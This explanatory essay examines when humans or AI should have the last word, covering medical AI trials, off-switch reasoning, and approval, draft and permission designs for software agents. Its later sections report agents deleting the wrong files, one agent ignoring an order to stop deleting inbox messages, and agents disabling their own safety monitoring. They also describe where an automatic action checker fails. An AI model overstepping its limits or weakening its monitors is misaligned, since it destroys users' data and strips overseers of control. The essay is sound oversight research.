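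People often fall short of such standards because the AI's answer influences their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions. Help from the AI raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the change was small and not significant, so people added least where the AI most needed correcting. Training may not solve the problem. In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given accurate advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included planted errors.

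### When AI alone beats professionals

Recent medical studies include several cases in which AI alone outperforms doctors. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors used AI. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors using AI didn't reliably beat AI alone.

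In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla conclude from such results that having humans correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. They list five tasks where AI already rivals or outperforms doctors, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease, and expect AI to work autonomously in some parts of medicine by 2030. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, hosts a copy of the essay.

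Some of the evidence goes against them. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which AI beat less experienced clinicians but not experts. A person working with an AI can also do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is abler than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court documents against a list of legal requirements. Without help, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they closed the gap and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them.

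Even detailed hospital records don't always show whether doctors should yield more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking as carefully. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, radiologists and the AI both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, but some of the clots may have dissolved with treatment.

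These results apply only partly to shared control. A radiologist and an AI are both trying to establish a fact about someone else, such as whether a patient has a clot, whereas the wishes of a person steering a robot arm towards lunch define success. The medical evidence is a reason for that person to let the machine estimate the distance to the plate, but it has little bearing on who should choose the meal.

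### The case for a human last word

Some people think a person should have the last word however accurate the machine becomes. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make this case for medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their argument that a doctor has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, and that AI can't take on these responsibilities. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, as saying "physicians have to be in the loop".

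On this view, authority has purposes besides accuracy. If a treatment goes wrong, the patient can ask a doctor to explain the decision, and a hospital or court can hold the doctor to account. According to epocrates, regulation and liability currently assume a supervising human, and insurers have no category for paying for care without a clinician. These rules could change, so they explain current practice better than they justify it. But removing the doctor before anyone else has accepted responsibility would leave patients less protected.

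A second reason for the machine to yield is that a person can correct errors the machine may be unable to detect. Its confidence may be too high, or its model may leave out something important. A human veto does a little harm when the machine is right and can prevent a great deal when it is wrong. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine gives each action a 99% chance of being good, but it may be badly overconfident, in which case only 70% of its actions are good. If the human judge errs 5% of the time, the veto is worth keeping when the chance of such overconfidence is above about 5%. If the judge errs 20% of the time, that chance has to be above about 35%. The veto is therefore worth keeping only if the person is a fairly good judge or the possible harm is very large.

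Making a doctor responsible for an AI's recommendations also does little to protect patients if the doctor approves hundreds a day and can't tell the good ones from the bad. Supporters of autonomous AI can fairly object that such a doctor may also block good treatment. Robert Wachter, a physician who debated the *JAMA* essay with its authors, accepts much of what they say about AI's diagnostic ability. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he replies that they undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing illness and choosing treatment, and that patients will probably continue to value it.

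A person can keep the last word without reviewing every decision. A machine could make routine choices alone, explain the unusual ones, and stop whenever someone tells it to. This gives the machine a much larger share of the decisions but preserves the person's power to correct it. It works less well where there is no time to intervene, or where people stop paying attention because they rarely need to.

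### What would settle the dispute

To learn whether the person or the machine should have the last word, researchers need to test four arrangements on the same cases: the person alone, the machine alone, the person deciding with the machine's advice, and the machine deciding unless the person stops it. Comparing people who have AI with people who don't can't answer the question. Most of the results in *AutoAnalysis* don't even include a test of the AI alone.

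With the joystick arm, participants could secretly record which cup they want before each reach. In some trials they should have a reason that the machine can't detect, such as knowing that one cup leaks. In others, the machine should have information that they lack, such as a temperature reading. Researchers could then calculate the value of the veto:

(bad actions stopped × harm avoided) − (good actions stopped × benefit lost)

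If this were negative even when people had information the machine lacked, the case for giving the machine a larger share of control would be very strong. If it were positive only in those trials, designers should keep the veto and help people recognize when they know something the machine doesn't.

Such a study would have to be large. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, researchers need about 10,000 reaches to see 100 natural mistakes. They could plant extra mistakes to save time, but people who see frequent mistakes may watch the machine more closely than they would at home.

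The dispute about responsibility is partly about values, so accuracy figures won't resolve all of it. Researchers can still test whether people with the last word can explain the decisions they approved, and whether their presence leads anyone to fix the machine sooner after it fails. If neither is true, a human last word would be hard to defend on grounds of responsibility or correction, though people might still want it for personal choices, such as what to have for lunch.

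## Which rules carry over to AI agents that act through software

Most of the systems discussed so far give the person a stick or a wheel. Someone using an AI agent instead types an instruction, such as "clean up the shared folder", and the agent works by itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which a language model proposes an action, such as deleting a file or running a program, and software called a *harness* carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task is done.

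Sharing control works differently with AI agents that act through software. A robot arm can move slightly further left, but an agent either sends an email or doesn't. Some of its actions can't be undone. The person gives one instruction instead of a stream of commands, so the agent has less evidence about what they want. It also works too fast for anyone to check each step as it happens.

Irreversible actions are rare but account for much of the reported harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models and classed 0.8% as irreversible. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss. The share among all such incidents is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a loss they can't reverse.

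Suppose a team's shared folder holds 500 files. Of these, 100 are exact duplicates and 150 belong to finished projects. One of the 150 is the only copy of a signed contract, but the agent doesn't know that the contract matters.

| Rule | What it becomes for an agent | In the shared folder | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blending | Editing a draft or plan | The user crosses the contract off a list of files to delete | Fails |
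| Expected-cost help | Choosing whether to act, ask, or do what suits several readings | The agent removes the duplicates and asks about the rest | Carries over with changes |
| Minimal-intervention filter | Permission limits and automatic checks | The agent can archive files but not destroy them | Carries over with changes |
| Explicit transfer | Approval requests and interruptions | The agent stops before it deletes anything permanently | Carries over |

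### Averaging fails, but editing works

If the user would keep the contract and the agent would delete it, no action lies halfway between. Deleting 75 of the 150 old files would be a compromise of a sort, but it would suit neither someone who wanted them all gone nor someone who needed them. (Averaging still works for robots that run vision-language-action models, because their movements are continuous.)

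Blending also averages two commands, so, as Banik and Hovakimyan point out, it requires the person to supply one at every time step. A user who types one sentence to a software agent may be doing something else by the agent's 200th action, leaving no human command to average.

People can still combine their judgement with the agent's by editing its work before it takes effect. If the agent lists the files it plans to delete, for example, the user can take a contract off the list and let the agent delete the rest. Either the user's choice or the agent's then applies to each file, much as each direction of a robot arm's movement can have its own blend weight. The user can likewise rewrite one sentence of an email the agent has drafted.

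Plans seem to get more scrutiny than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well as asking about individual actions along the way. Editing a plan, like blending, aims to use both parties' judgement, but it doesn't combine their commands mathematically.

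### Act, ask, or do what suits every reading

Expected-cost help suits agents better because it compares whole actions. Suppose the agent estimates a 50% chance that the user wants only the duplicates removed, a 30% chance that they also want the old projects archived, and a 20% chance that they also want the old projects deleted. The table shows how many minutes each choice might save the team.

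| Agent's choice | User wants only duplicates removed (50%) | User also wants old projects archived (30%) | User also wants old projects deleted (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Also archive old projects | −10 | 30 | 25 | 9 |
| Also delete old projects | −600 | −600 | 30 | −474 |
| Ask, then do what the user wants | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25, minus the cost of asking |

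Removing the duplicates helps whatever the user meant, just as moving the hand straight ahead between two cups helps whichever cup the user wants. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 5 minutes of the user's time, and the agent can remove the duplicates while it waits. Deleting the old projects would be better than removing only the duplicates if the agent were more than 98% sure that the user wanted them deleted.

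Javdani and colleagues' approximation would need to be changed to decide when to ask the user a question, because it assigns no value to gathering information. This matters little with a joystick, but after a single typed instruction, asking may be the only way to learn more.

An agent can choose which questions to ask by *information gain*, the amount an answer should reduce its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this to agents that use software tools. In one example, the agent asks a question after an action fails because a detail is missing. A vague request to delete a file gives no such signal, because deleting the wrong file doesn't cause an error. Information gain also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess could do. Asking whether to name an archive "Old" or "Archive" may resolve as much uncertainty as asking whether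 to delete a contract.

Telling a model to ask when unsure isn't enough, as Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found. Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They instead trained a model by rewarding each question with

log P(right answer | user's reply) − log P(right answer | no reply)

where a second, fixed model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the question earns log 4, or about 1.4. Another reward teaches the model to ask only when a request really is ambiguous. The trained model beat the strongest rival method on three sets of questions, but these tested answers to questions, not actions with consequences.

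In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents' actions on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). They worded each task in 32 ways that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran mostly on smaller models, with approval requests turned off.

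| Instruction | Agents acted | Did only what the user intended, when they acted |
|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Target very vague | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| Mistake would do little damage | 65.5% | 42.4% |
| Mistake would affect shared or live systems | 64.0% | 43.0% |

Agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. They asked more questions when the target was unclear but were almost as willing to act when a mistake would do more damage. An agent that weighed the expected harm of a mistake would have been much more cautious with live systems.

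The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. One OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with the company's own harness, but in 10.5% with another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model a specific tool for asking the user. If so, designers can easily get agents to ask more questions, though not necessarily better ones.

In everyday use, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Simple tasks can also be dangerous, since one simple command can delete the contract.

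### Limits on what the agent may do

A filter for agents needs a new definition of safety. In the shared folder, the safe set could contain every state from which the team can still recover its files. The agent could move the contract to an archive but not erase it permanently. The filter can then allow most of the cleaning without estimating what the user wants.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that works this way. It holds the agent's changes as drafts and alters the real files only when the user *commits* the changes. The agent sees the folder as though its changes had taken effect, and can inspect and undo them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user.

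Drafts don't help when the harm happens outside the folder, such as when an agent sends an email that can't be taken back. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' reports, so their filesystem asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

Other limits require judgement about the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model that checks risky actions before they happen. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In an example very like the shared folder, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant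 only the copies on their own computer.

The check has two stages. A fast first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. A slower second pass rechecked everything flagged and cut this to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from about 7% with the first pass alone to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true figure for the full check could be from about 9% to 30%.

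In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A filter on a car rarely has this problem, because almost no one wants to hit a wall. Deleting a file may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, so a filter that permits some deletions has to estimate the user's intent.

A filter for agents also usually can't make small corrections the way a barrier filter does when it brakes gently. It has to block the action or replace it with another, such as archiving. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

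### Approval requests and interruptions

Explicit transfer is in one way easier with an agent than with a car. A car keeps moving while its driver prepares to take over, but an agent's work can usually be paused until the user returns. The agent can also stop at a natural point, just before an action.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods from older research on transferring control can govern when agents act, ask or hand back control. These methods already weigh the quality of each party's decisions against delays and the burden of coordination, and some cover actions that are urgent or that people can interrupt. For agents, the paper would add whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, whether a person is available, and how uncertain a tool's effects are. If the disk is nearly full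 and the user is asleep, for example, the agent could archive the old projects at once but leave any deletion until morning.

Banik and Hovakimyan's condition for an override, an expected saving of at least h/p, also applies to interrupting an agent. Suppose an interruption takes one minute of the user's time (h). If the agent is spending 20 minutes sorting files, the chance that the interruption works (p) might be 0.9, so interrupting is worthwhile if it would save at least about 1.1 minutes. If the agent is about to erase the contract in a fraction of a second, p might be 0.01, and the interruption would have to save at least 100 minutes. People can therefore supervise long, reversible work by interrupting it, but they need to approve irreversible actions beforehand.

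Experienced users already rely more on interruption. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

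Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but people who approve every action have less reason to interrupt, and agents left alone may go wrong more often. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

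Requiring people to approve every action adds little safety if they approve by habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Testers | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
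| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by this party alone | 6 | 800 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. The testers had nothing of their own at risk and Anthropic sells the product, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the gap between the testers and the check is very large. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still let 11% of dangerous commands through.

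People can review more carefully when an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. If testers' catch rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, a person who reviews everything will catch an average of 0.32 dangerous actions. If the agent asks about only 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the average is 0.51. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and similarly finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer. In both cases in the example, the person catches fewer than one of the four dangerous actions on average, which is a reason to combine approvals with limits and drafts.

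*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether letting users write their own rules is a better way to reduce approval requests. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that an automatic check had flagged. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including deletion.

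| | Approve every action | Approve flagged actions | Write own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Agreed to delete an old timesheet, when asked | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The automatic check had flagged all seven, but people still approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might have wanted anyway. Still, more than a third of those asked agreed to a permanent deletion that nobody had requested.

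Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw only a few requests, written in plain language. An approval request for the shared folder should therefore name the consequence, such as "permanently delete the only copy of this contract", and not just show a command.

### Who can change the limit

All these protections depend on the agent leaving them in place. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Even without a hostile aim, an agent that reads its instructions loosely may remove a limit that blocks its task, if it is able to.

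An agent should therefore not be able to change the rule that limits it, because asking it to respect the rule is much weaker protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when told to. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent lost an instruction when the harness shortened the record of a long session. The off-switch game has a related weakness, since it gives a machine a reason to accept correction only while the machine is uncertain.

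Some designs already put the agent's limits outside its control. In Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, only the user can commit the agent's changes. By default, Claude Code's automatic check blocks the agent's attempts to edit its own permission settings. This separation is a drawback when the limit itself needs work, such as when a company wants an agent to repair its monitoring software. The agent can propose a change, but a person, or a system the agent can't alter, should decide whether to apply it.

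The team might keep every file deleted from the shared folder for 30 days. The agent's account could have permission to move files into the bin, but not to empty it or shorten the 30 days. Even if the agent misread "clean up" completely, the team would still have a month to find the contract.
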